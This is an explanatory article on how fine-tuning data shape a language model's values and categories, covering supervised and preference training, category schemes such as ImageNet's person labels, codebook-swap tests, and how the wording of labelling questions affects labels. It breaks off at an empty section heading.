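# How fine-tuning data encodes values and categories in foundation models

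## What fine-tuning changes in a general-purpose model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to prepare a general-purpose model for a particular job, such as answering questions in a chat window or sorting forum posts for moderators. People choose, write, label or rank the examples, and their choices affect the model's skill at the job and also how it interprets an expression, which kinds of thing it tells apart, and what it recommends or refuses.

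Fine-tuning starts with a foundation model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many uses. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished. A language model of this kind first learns from text in a stage called pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining needs no labels because the text itself contains the correct next tokens, so it can use enormous amounts of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of models from Meta, reported pretraining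 on 2 trillion tokens.

A base model continues text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lambert also gave two large models the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied the right name, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The fine-tuned model Tülu 3 405B also supplied the name, but it responded as if to a question, adding only the dates of the president's two terms before stopping.

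*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Another reason to fine-tune is that a model that matches its data perfectly will repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognise the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Someone therefore has to decide which of a base model's possible outputs it should produce.

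### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers written by people or, increasingly, by other models. These datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, and Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 demonstrations after finding that a few thousand careful examples worked better than millions from outside suppliers. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

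The developer first wraps each demonstration in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The model then assigns a probability to the first token of the example answer, to the second token given the first, and so on to the end. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer, and SFT adjusts the weights to make it as large as possible:

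maximise Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t in the example answer. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate users.

If the model gives a token in the example a probability of 0.1, that token contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3, to the example's log-likelihood. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the contribution rises to about −0.2. A token that already had a probability of 0.95 can gain almost nothing. Training therefore acts mainly on the places where the example differs from what the model would have written anyway. *PriFT* (2026) bases a training method on this point. It uses the probability that the model gave a token before SFT as an estimate of "prior support", and treats low support as a sign that the model may have to change more.

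The formula is the same for facts and rules of conduct. Touvron and colleagues printed two of their demonstrations side by side. In one, a labeller (a person who writes, rates or categorises training data) wrote a poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements. In the other, the prompt asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, and the labeller declines, saying that intentionally hurting someone's feelings "is never acceptable". That is a moral position, and a rather absolute one, since the user had asked to be the target. Training teaches it the same way it teaches the order of the elements, by making each token of the labeller's answer more probable.

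### Training on preferences

A demonstration contains one answer to copy and no information about worse ones. Preference training adds a comparison by using pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. For Llama 2, labellers wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated how much better their choice was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons.

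Learning from pairs requires some assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score s and lets the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The symbol σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 0.5 higher, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62, so A should win roughly 62% of comparisons. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

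The formula also has only one scale. If 62 labellers in 100 firmly prefer A because they belong to one community, and the other 38 just as firmly prefer B because they belong to another, the best-fitting gap is about 0.5. The gap would be the same if all 100 belonged to one community and split 62 to 38 because they found the answers hard to tell apart.

Several methods turn such data into a change in the model:

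- A **reward model** is a language model whose final part the developer has replaced, so that it puts out one score for an answer. Training minimises −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)), which pushes the two scores apart in the direction the labellers chose. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the main model to write answers that score higher, normally with a penalty for moving too far from where it began.
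- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by β log(p/p₀), where p is the probability the model now gives that answer, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β governs how closely training holds the model to that copy. Each update raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, and the push is strongest where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order.
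- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets it out, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and scores each of them, for instance with a reward model. The group's average serves as the baseline: answers above it become more probable and answers below it less so. When most of the answers agree there is little to compare, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, note that the training signal weakens.

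SFT, DPO and GRPO can each update every weight in the model or only a small set of added weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the common way to add them, the low-rank adapter. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen while training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer computes with W₀ + BA. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 2 together hold 49,152. A developer can therefore store many adapters and swap them on one base model.

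InstructGPT was trained in three stages: SFT, reward modeling, and reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 are longer and vary a good deal. Lambert describes pipelines that train several specialist models and merge their skills into one, with much of the effort spent on reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program can't check whether a joke is offensive, so the training signal for such questions still has to come from people or from a model that stands in for them.

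### Meaning, classification and norm

Fine-tuning data can encode meanings, classifications, and norms, which are easy to confuse. A meaning is what a word or expression covers. A classification determines which categories exist and where each one ends. A norm is a standard for what is good or allowed.

Take an invented case. A music forum wants a model to help its moderators, and under a video of a friend's concert someone has posted:

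> that set was filthy, you absolute menace

Among the people who post there, "filthy" means superb and "menace" is a term of affection.

The forum's staff begin with a category scheme, the list of categories into which labellers must sort comments: threat, insult, obscenity, or none of these. They add a codebook of written definitions, which defines an insult as a remark that demeans another person. In choosing these categories and definitions, the staff are already classifying, before anyone looks at the comment. The list has no category for mock abuse between friends, so labellers will have to label the comment an insult or none of these.

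A labeller who uses the slang then reads the text as praise and chooses "none of these", while one who doesn't sees two hostile words aimed at a person and chooses "insult". At this step the labeller's interpretation enters the data, but it is easy to miss because the file records only the category.

The norm is the forum's rule that moderators remove insults. Another forum could use the same scheme and labels but allow insults.

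Suppose a training prompt quotes a forum comment containing the slang word "filthy" and asks what a moderator should do. The example answer is "Remove it, because it insults another member." The word "insults" reflects both a reading of the slang and a judgment about what counts as an insult, while "remove it" applies a rule. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the whole answer without separating these elements. A preference pair records only that a labeller preferred this answer to one that leaves the comment up. That record is the same whether the labeller misread "filthy", defined insults more broadly than the codebook does, or wanted a stricter forum. Each problem needs a different fix. A misreading calls for a labeller who knows the slang, and a bad category boundary calls for a new codebook. Relabelling can't settle a dispute over the rule, so whoever has authority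 over the forum must decide.

Meta's preference data reflect decisions about both categories and values. Meta had labellers judge helpfulness and safety separately, because an answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as instructions for making a bomb, and it trained a reward model for each. It also excluded every pair in which the preferred answer was unsafe and the rejected one safe, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. This exclusion added a norm to the data after labelling and overruled the labellers who had preferred the unsafe answers.

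### What a model's "value" is, and what pretraining has already supplied

A model's value is a consistent tendency in how it answers questions that call for a judgement of what is good or right. The term implies nothing about inner experience. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures values by the stance a model's answers take: support, neutral or oppose. The researchers excluded factual questions, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", and used ones that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They wrote 50 such questions on each of 11 topics, drew five answers to each from the model under study, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability of each stance. The averages for a topic are the model's value on it. On immigration, for example, a model might score 0.5 support, 0.4 neutral and 0.1 oppose. The figures depend on the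 choice of questions and on GPT-4o's estimates, though two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and found 92% agreement.

A base model has tendencies of this kind before anyone fine-tunes it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats them as a baseline and compares 106 models under neutral conditions, with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation). Fine-tuning can strengthen such a tendency, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues trained one small base model, Llama-3-3B, on two public sets of demonstrations. WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share on immigration by 0.38, so the combined share of support and opposition fell by the same amount. Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, changed the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised support by 0.15. The training method also matters,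 and different stages can have opposite effects. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in one open model rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning can change a model. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use. Lambert rejects this as a general account because reinforcement learning can now take a base model well beyond a change of style, to long chains of reasoning and higher scores on hard tests. But he agrees that light fine-tuning mostly draws out what is already in the base model. Adapting a model to one forum or one country's rules is usually light fine-tuning, so it should be easier where the pretraining text was rich in the relevant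 language and opinions. The adapted model should also inherit the base model's defects, as Bommasani and colleagues warned.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label their fine-tuning data. They wrote that their procedure had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those labellers and the researchers themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

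## Drawing up the categories and their definitions

Whoever commissions the work usually decides which categories exist and what each one covers before labelling starts. Labellers can't record a distinction that is missing from the list of categories. A model trained on the music forum's labels, for instance, would get no sign that mock abuse between friends exists.

### Whose assumptions a category carries

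In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) argued that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. They thought this was inescapable and not bad in itself, but still an ethical choice and a dangerous one, because people and whole regions gain or lose by how an institution sorts them. The book also looks at how a classification scheme becomes invisible, so that people fill in a form without noticing that somebody designed it.

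Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about the data-labelling industry in *Discipline and Label*. Most labellers live in the Global South, while the people who write their instructions typically work in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. For legal and policy reasons, these writers tend to use "state categories" for race and gender, the ones found on census forms and identity cards. A labeller in Kenya might therefore sort photographs of strangers into the racial groups of the United States census. The instructions present these groups as self-evident, and labellers rarely have a way to dispute the definitions, which are set by whoever pays for the labels.

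This is a theoretical argument built on earlier studies of labelling work. Smart and colleagues did not measure how many labels would change if people in the labellers' own country rewrote the scheme. Part of the argument needs no measurement, since labellers cannot choose a category that the scheme leaves out. The size of the effect in practice does need to be measured, and it probably varies a good deal by task. For example, a scheme for traffic signs should work across countries better than a scheme for insults.

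### The person categories of ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled images, announced in 2009, that researchers have used to train and compare image-recognition systems. It predates today's foundation models and holds pictures instead of conversations, but few category schemes have such a well-documented public history. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy. WordNet includes slurs and obsolete words, as a dictionary has good reason to do, but ImageNet's makers then searched for pictures to match each entry.

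Members of the ImageNet team counted 2,832 categories of people in the dataset (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Fairer Datasets*). In 2009 the team had dropped every category whose WordNet definition marked it as offensive, but other offensive categories remained. The labelling procedure gave workers no way to reject them. A worker saw one category, its definition and a set of images from search engines, and clicked on every image that showed the category.

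The procedure also gave some categories a meaning that nobody had written down. A photograph doesn't usually show whether someone is Bahamian, but search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, such as people in traditional Bahamian costume. Workers then confirmed those pictures as correct. A model trained on them could learn to label people's nationality by their costume.

The person categories drew wide attention in 2019 through ImageNet Roulette, an online art project by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen that applied the labels to photographs of its visitors. That September The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that the ImageNet team had classed 438 categories as offensive in any context and another 1,155 as sensitive, meaning they could offend in some contexts. Yang and colleagues report that twelve graduate students in one university department flagged these 1,593 categories,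 which held 600,040 images, as "unsafe". They included slurs, but also "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist". Online workers then rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining category brought a picture to mind, and only 158 categories scored 4 or more.

ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full dataset. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, put the number at 2,674 (2,832 minus 158). They also examined 65 models in a large public library of image models and found that only one had used the cleaned version, although 20 came out after its release. Most of the others had used the 2011 version or private copies held by Google and Microsoft.

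Luccioni and Crawford criticized the corrected list too. It still includes "friend" and "stranger", which describe relationships that a photograph can't show, and its images of a "rapper" are all of Black men. They also object that Yang and colleagues never explain for whom the remaining categories are "safe". The objection is fair, because the corrected list reflects the assumptions of twelve graduate students, just as the original reflected those of WordNet's compilers.

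### The case for shared categories

Defenders of common schemes can reply that labels from different people are useless unless everyone sorts by the same rules, and that detecting unequal treatment requires categories to count by. Yang and colleagues' own study supports them. After removing most of the person categories, the team had to create new ones to check whether the remaining images represented people fairly. It started with the attributes named in United States anti-discrimination law, such as race, religion, disability and family status, and kept the three it thought were visible in a picture: skin colour, gender and age. Workers then labelled the people in each image by gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age (one of four bands). Counting these labels showed that some groups were underrepresented, which would otherwise have remained an impression.

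Written definitions help with consistency as well. In *Autocompleting inequality*, a study of fine-tuning in the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, Zajko (2025) notes that labelling instructions are meant to standardise the work of people who never meet, and that a company can check afterwards how consistent the labellers were. A definition also gives outsiders something to dispute. If a moderator removes a comment as an insult, its author can argue that it demeans nobody and so doesn't fit the codebook's definition. The author couldn't make that argument if each labeller used a private standard.

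These are good reasons to have some shared scheme, but they don't favour any particular one. An audit can also measure only the groups that its categories distinguish. Yang and colleagues used "unsure" both for pictures too unclear to judge and for people whose appearance fits neither "male" nor "female", so we can't tell from their figures how well ImageNet represents the second group. The critics Luccioni and Crawford hold that sorting people's identities from photographs is wrong in itself, but they had to do the same sorting to report that every "rapper" was a Black man.

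The remaining questions are who may write and amend the scheme, and how openly they do it. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose participants agreed to take part, received payment and supplied their own age and gender labels, though its makers still needed categories. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) propose changing the vocabulary from bias to positionality. Calling a system biased implies that it departs from a standard, which speakers usually leave unstated. Their example is a website that requires users to register under their real names. One can test whether the rule falls harder on some groups than on others, but the test won't settle what a real name is, who decides, or whether the site needs the rule. The site has taken a position on each of these questions, and Murray-Rust and colleagues want developers to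 state such positions openly.

They suggest distinguishing between the position of a system's creators, the behaviour they intend, and the system's actual behaviour. For a category scheme, this would mean recording who wrote it and for what purpose, then comparing that purpose with the resulting labels.

### Norms in a list of risks

Category schemes for chatbots often present rules of conduct as topics. In 2023 Meta asked labellers working on Llama 2 to write prompts that might draw unsafe answers from the model, and sorted the possible subjects into three groups. "Illicit and criminal activities" included terrorism and theft. "Hateful and harmful activities" included defamation and eating disorders. Meta called the third group, which included medical, financial and legal questions, "unqualified advice".

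The category name "unqualified advice" implies that the model has no standing to answer, whereas "medical questions" would only describe a subject. A labeller who files a question about a child's fever under "unqualified advice" already has a good idea of the approved response. People who live a day's travel from the nearest doctor might judge that response very differently.

Meta also gave the labellers a list of "attack vectors", meaning styles of question that could bring out bad behaviour. It includes misspelling, role play, psychological manipulation and non-English languages. There was a technical reason for the last of these. About 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text was in English, so safety training might well hold up less reliably in other languages. All the same, the list classes the everyday speech of most of the world's people as a method of attack. (Drawing up harm categories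 for one particular place is a separate job, which comes later.)

Meta also instructed labellers to put harmlessness ahead of being informative or helpful when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. It used its criteria to select the labellers as well. In one of the entrance tests, applicants had to agree with those criteria on 80% of the answers.

Zajko read documents of this kind from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and concluded that the values that matter most in fine-tuning are commercial. In his view, "safety" mainly means protecting the company from scandal and lawsuits. He points to the labelling form for OpenAI's InstructGPT, where the item on denigrating people covers ten "protected classes", including race, sex, age and disability. He argues that when companies address bias, they typically leave out inequalities of economic class and give little or no attention to social divisions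 specific to countries in the Global South.

The documents are good evidence of which categories the companies wrote, but weaker evidence of why. The people who wrote "unqualified advice" do seem to have been worried about liability. But a list of protected classes could also come from the law or from the writers' own convictions. Yang and colleagues, who were not selling a chatbot, also started from a legal list.

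### Whether a model learns the definition

A definition can be rewritten quickly, but a model already fine-tuned on the old labels may not follow the new wording, because it may have learned to reproduce those labels without using any definition. An ordinary accuracy test can't show whether a model is applying the definition or reproducing past labels, since both nearly always give the same answer. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities by making the definition and the past labels give different answers.

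The researchers used three collections of political texts that people had already labelled. One holds news reports of protest events in the United States, with eight categories in its codebook. Another holds reports of political violence in Pakistan, with 12 categories. The third holds sentences from party platforms, sorted by policy into 49 categories. For each collection, the researchers moved every definition, word for word, to a different label. They made ten such rearrangements and tested the models on 1,000 documents per collection.

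Here is how a swap works, with simplified definitions and an invented report. Suppose the codebook defines RALLY as a gathering in support of a cause and PROTEST as a gathering against something. A newspaper writes:

> Three hundred people met outside the statehouse on Saturday to back a bill on free school meals.

The original codebook defines RALLY as "a gathering in support of a cause", so RALLY is the right label for a text describing one. If the definitions of RALLY and PROTEST are swapped, the right label becomes PROTEST. A careful person using the new codebook would choose PROTEST, even if it felt odd. A model that chooses PROTEST has followed the new definition, while one that chooses RALLY has kept the original mapping between texts and labels. The model might also choose another label, such as MARCH, or produce something that isn't on the list.

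Mishra and colleagues first ran the test on Mistral-7B, a small open model, without further training. They then fine-tuned the model on the original human labels, using a low-rank adapter for each collection, and repeated the test with the same documents and rearrangements.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Change in following the definition after fine-tuning | Change in keeping the original label after fine-tuning |
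|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | 10.75% | 55.80% | −3.92 points | +10.81 points |
| Political violence | 12.87% | 20.93% | −0.18 points | +29.44 points |
| Party platforms | 3.24% | 30.25% | −0.12 points | +7.78 points |

On protest events, the untrained model followed the new definition less often than the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight options. On the other two collections, more than half of its answers matched neither the new definition nor the original label, so its failure to follow the new definitions seems to reflect confusion over the rearranged codebook as much as a tendency to keep the original labels.

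The researchers repeated the exercise with Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning increased agreement with the original labels in all six combinations of model and collection, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Both models followed the definition less often on protest events, and three other cases showed no reliable change. Only Llama on party platforms followed the definition more often, by about 2 points, while its agreement with the original labels rose by 4.6. The fine-tuned models also scored better under the original codebook in all six cases, so a developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the models now understood the categories better.

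This result is unsurprising given how supervised fine-tuning works. Training raises the probability of the label that a person gave each text. The definitions are the same in every example, so they can't help the model predict which texts were labeled RALLY and which PROTEST. A model can do very well by learning which texts go with which labels, and training doesn't reward it for using the codebook's definitions. Training on data with varied definitions might give a different result, but Mishra and colleagues did not try it.

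The audit is a limited guide for anyone revising a scheme because it moves whole definitions between labels. Mishra and colleagues state that it therefore doesn't test whether a model can learn new category boundaries, which is what most real revisions require. For example, the music forum might decide that mock abuse between friends no longer counts as an insult, and the word "insult" would still fit its definition. A model could fail the swap test but handle that change correctly, or pass the test and get the change wrong. The models tested were also small or mid-sized open models from 2023 and 2024, well behind the best of late 2026. Within that range, size alone didn't solve the problem. In a smaller trial with one rearrangement and 200 documents per collection, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definition in 24.5% of protest reports and kept the original label in 57%. On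 party platforms it never followed the new definition.

### Changing definitions, names and examples together

Mishra and colleagues also tested changing the examples along with the definitions. This time they left the models' weights alone and put labelled examples in the prompt, choosing for each document the training texts most similar to it. The examples greatly improved accuracy on two of the collections. For Mistral on political violence, the codebook alone gave a weighted F1 of 0.55 (a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the items in each category and adds fewer wrong ones). Adding twenty examples raised it to 0.77. But giving each document the most common label among its twenty most similar training texts, without using a language model, scored 0.76, so most of the improvement came from those texts' labels.

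They then swapped two labels in each collection, such as PROTEST and RALLY. With the definitions changed, Mistral scored 0.22 on protest events, measured against the new scheme, when the examples kept their old labels and 0.57 when the same examples carried the new ones. On political violence, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.74. Llama-3.3-70B improved by similar amounts, though in most comparisons both models still scored somewhat lower than under the original scheme. The gap was wider when they rearranged every definition at once. Mistral scored about 0.02 with the old examples and between 0.49 and 0.70 with relabelled ones.

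The category names also affected the results. In another run with changed definitions but the same examples, the researchers replaced the familiar names with neutral identifiers. Mistral's score rose from 0.22 to 0.48 on protest events but barely moved on political violence. Words like "rally" and "march" appear often in pretraining data with their everyday meanings, which may be why a new definition has trouble displacing those meanings.

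Definitions still have some effect. When the researchers swapped the labels on the examples and supplied no codebook, 69% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers on the affected protest categories switched to the other label. With the original codebook in the prompt, only 20% switched. On political violence, however, 79% still switched even with the codebook.

Anyone who revises a scheme should therefore change the definitions, label names and examples together, as Mishra and colleagues advise. If a category only gets a new name, a program can relabel the old examples. If its boundary moves, someone has to reread the examples near the boundary, because the old labels don't record which side of the new line they fall on. When the forum exempts mock abuse, for example, a person must reread every comment marked "insult" to find the ones that are joking between friends. It is best to replace a familiar word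 that no longer fits its definition. If "insult" is to cover only remarks meant to wound, a name such as "hostile insult" gives the model less to unlearn.

A swap test then shows how far the model depends on the written definitions. The developer takes a few hundred items with trusted labels, swaps the definitions of two categories, and counts how many answers follow the new definition, keep the old label or do neither. The test is worth running before and after fine-tuning, with several pairs of categories, and once more with neutral names in place of the real ones. If many answers keep the old label, rewriting the codebook alone probably won't change what the model does. The test doesn't measure how the model handles a shifted boundary between categories, so the developer also needs a separate set of borderline items labelled under the new definition.

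Old copies of the data can undo all of this, as they did with ImageNet. Luccioni and Crawford ask researchers to check which version of a dataset they are using, and ask the field for clearer ways of retiring old ones. A version number on the codebook and every file of fine-tuning examples would let a later developer see which definitions the labels follow.

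## Wording the question that labellers answer

Once the music forum has settled its categories, it has to decide what to ask about each comment. It could ask labellers whether the comment demeans another person, and have a program treat every "yes" as a breach of the rule against insults. Or it could show labellers the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. The first question produces factual labels, and the second produces normative labels. If the rule depends only on whether a comment demeans someone, the two kinds of label should agree, but in practice they often don't.

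### Whether a feature is present or a rule is broken

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of label under four invented rules. Each rule listed three features, and an item with any one of them broke the rule. The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and had 20 people label every item in each condition. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the groups for each rule separate.

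In the factual condition, labellers said yes or no to each of the three features and were not told about the rule. The researchers counted a labeller's answers as a "violation" if they included a yes to any feature. In the normative condition, labellers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

| Setting | Features the rule forbids | Average gap per item, in either direction | Extra violations from factual labels |
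|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | About 10 points | Under 8 points |
| Meals (school) | High sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets (dogs in an apartment building) | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
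| Comments (online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscenity | About 10 points | Under 8 points |

Factual labels yielded more violations in all four settings. Labellers in the normative condition were also less likely to mark a feature as present, for 11 of the 12 features. For example, they labelled the same meal "high in sugar" less often when a ban depended on it. The gap was widest where labellers disagreed about the facts. Among meals on which at least a fifth of them disagreed, 63% received significantly different labels in the two conditions, compared with 38% of all meals.

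Balagopalan and colleagues ran a control condition to test whether the labels differed only because people in the normative condition knew more about the situation. An outfit may show a lot of skin for an office and very little for a party. The control asked about the features but added the context, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Its labels still differed significantly from the normative ones in all four settings. For meals and pets, the added context made no significant difference to the factual labels. In smaller checks, asking about compliance instead of violation had no significant effect, and neither did asking for the verdict after the features.

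The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could harm someone, because a wrong accusation is more serious than a wrong description. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary forum comments, most of which are plainly harmless.

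### How an if-then rule adds up doubts

Here is an invented case. Twenty labellers read a comment on a forum that forbids insults, threats and obscenity. Five of them see an insult, four other people see a threat, and another three see obscene language. No feature has convinced more than a quarter of the group. Yet 12 of the 20 people have marked something, so an if-then rule applied to each person's answers yields 60% "violation". (A program that took a majority vote on each feature before applying the rule would find no violation at all.)

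This arithmetic can't explain the gap by itself, since people in the normative condition judged by the same three features. But it magnifies small changes in how readily people see those features. Suppose that, with a rule in view, one fewer person reports each feature. The counts fall to four, three and two, and the violation share drops from 60% to 45%, although each feature has moved by only 5 points.

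A rule that requires several features at once tends to have the opposite effect. If 80% of labellers see each of three required features, and their judgments of the three are independent, about 51% will see all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A developer who plans to build verdicts from factual labels should therefore check whether the rule joins its features with "or" or "and".

### What models learned from each kind of label

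Balagopalan and colleagues then fine-tuned classifiers on each set of labels, using ResNet-50 for the images and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested both versions on new items with normative labels. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40% label noise to the training data, or from removing 50 to 95% of it. On the comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT improved accuracy by about 2 points, while keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5 points, though results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs.

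Some loss was built into the test because the normative labels served as the answer key. The experiment shows that the loss is large for a choice that many developers don't notice they are making.

The experiment used small classifiers, and nobody seems to have repeated it by fine-tuning a current language model on the two kinds of label. The effect should be in the same direction, since supervised fine-tuning makes whatever label the data contains more probable, but its size may differ because a large model already has tendencies about rules and violations from pretraining.

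*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models 697 scenarios, each with two equally qualified candidates who differed in traits such as race or gender. It asked who was likely to be chosen and, separately, who should be, then subtracted the share of equal verdicts on the "likely" question from the share on the "should" question. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at +0.55. For GPT-5.5 it was −0.14, or +0.02 without an instruction to pick one candidate. In a simplified prompt, removing a single cue word such as "should" or "likely" shifted a model's average by as much as 0.46. So wording affects models' answers too, but the study compares predicting with deciding, and a labeller who marks a comment as demeaning isn't predicting what a moderator will do.

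*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) provides the closer parallel. Six judge models, which are language models that grade another model's answers, checked 500 conversations against 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. They did this once with all the rules together and once with each rule alone. Breaking any rule should count as breaking the set, so the two procedures should agree. They disagreed on roughly 40 to 80% of the conversations, depending on the judge, almost always because the judge was more lenient when it had all the rules. For example, when an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it had only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it had all 57.

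The pattern resembles the human one, but both procedures use questions about violations, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of asking about facts. It also doesn't establish that the separate verdicts were the accurate ones. If a judge wrongly reported each of 57 rules as broken 2% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would report at least one violation in 68% of conversations that broke no rules.

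### Asking for the labeller's own view or for a policy's

A question can also leave open whose standard the labeller should use. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "descriptive" instructions, which invite labellers to apply their own beliefs, from "prescriptive" ones, which tell them to apply a single belief set out in written guidelines.

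Their word "descriptive" has a different meaning from the one in Balagopalan and colleagues' paper, where it refers to labels about facts. Balagopalan and colleagues in fact class both of Röttger's types as descriptive, on the ground that each asks whether a text is hateful and neither asks whether it violates a policy. The two distinctions can vary independently, as these invented questions for the music forum show:

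| | The labeller's own standard | The forum's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Is a feature present?** | Do you find this comment demeaning? | Does this comment demean someone, as the codebook defines it? |
| **Is it acceptable?** | Do you think this comment should stay up? | Does this comment break the forum's rule against insults? |

Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 labellers into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group received detailed guidelines and answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between labellers, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20 in the first group,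 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the control group.

The control group matters most for anyone writing instructions. Mentioning "criteria" did not increase agreement among labellers when the criteria were only a short definition, and the labellers seem to have fallen back on their own views. Röttger and colleagues recommend that guidelines include explanations and worked examples, but they tested their guidelines as a whole, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the examples contribute.

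Inviting personal views suits a developer who wants to learn how opinion varies, or how acceptable a model's answers would be to different users. It needs many labellers per item, drawn from the population in question, and the developer can't tell a real difference of belief from a careless click. Imposing a policy suits a moderation system that must apply one rule to everybody. Disagreement then signals that a labeller has made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer can fix either. High agreement doesn't make the policy a good one. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two approaches, because these datasets neither record a range of beliefs properly nor apply one consistently.

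### Question order and layout

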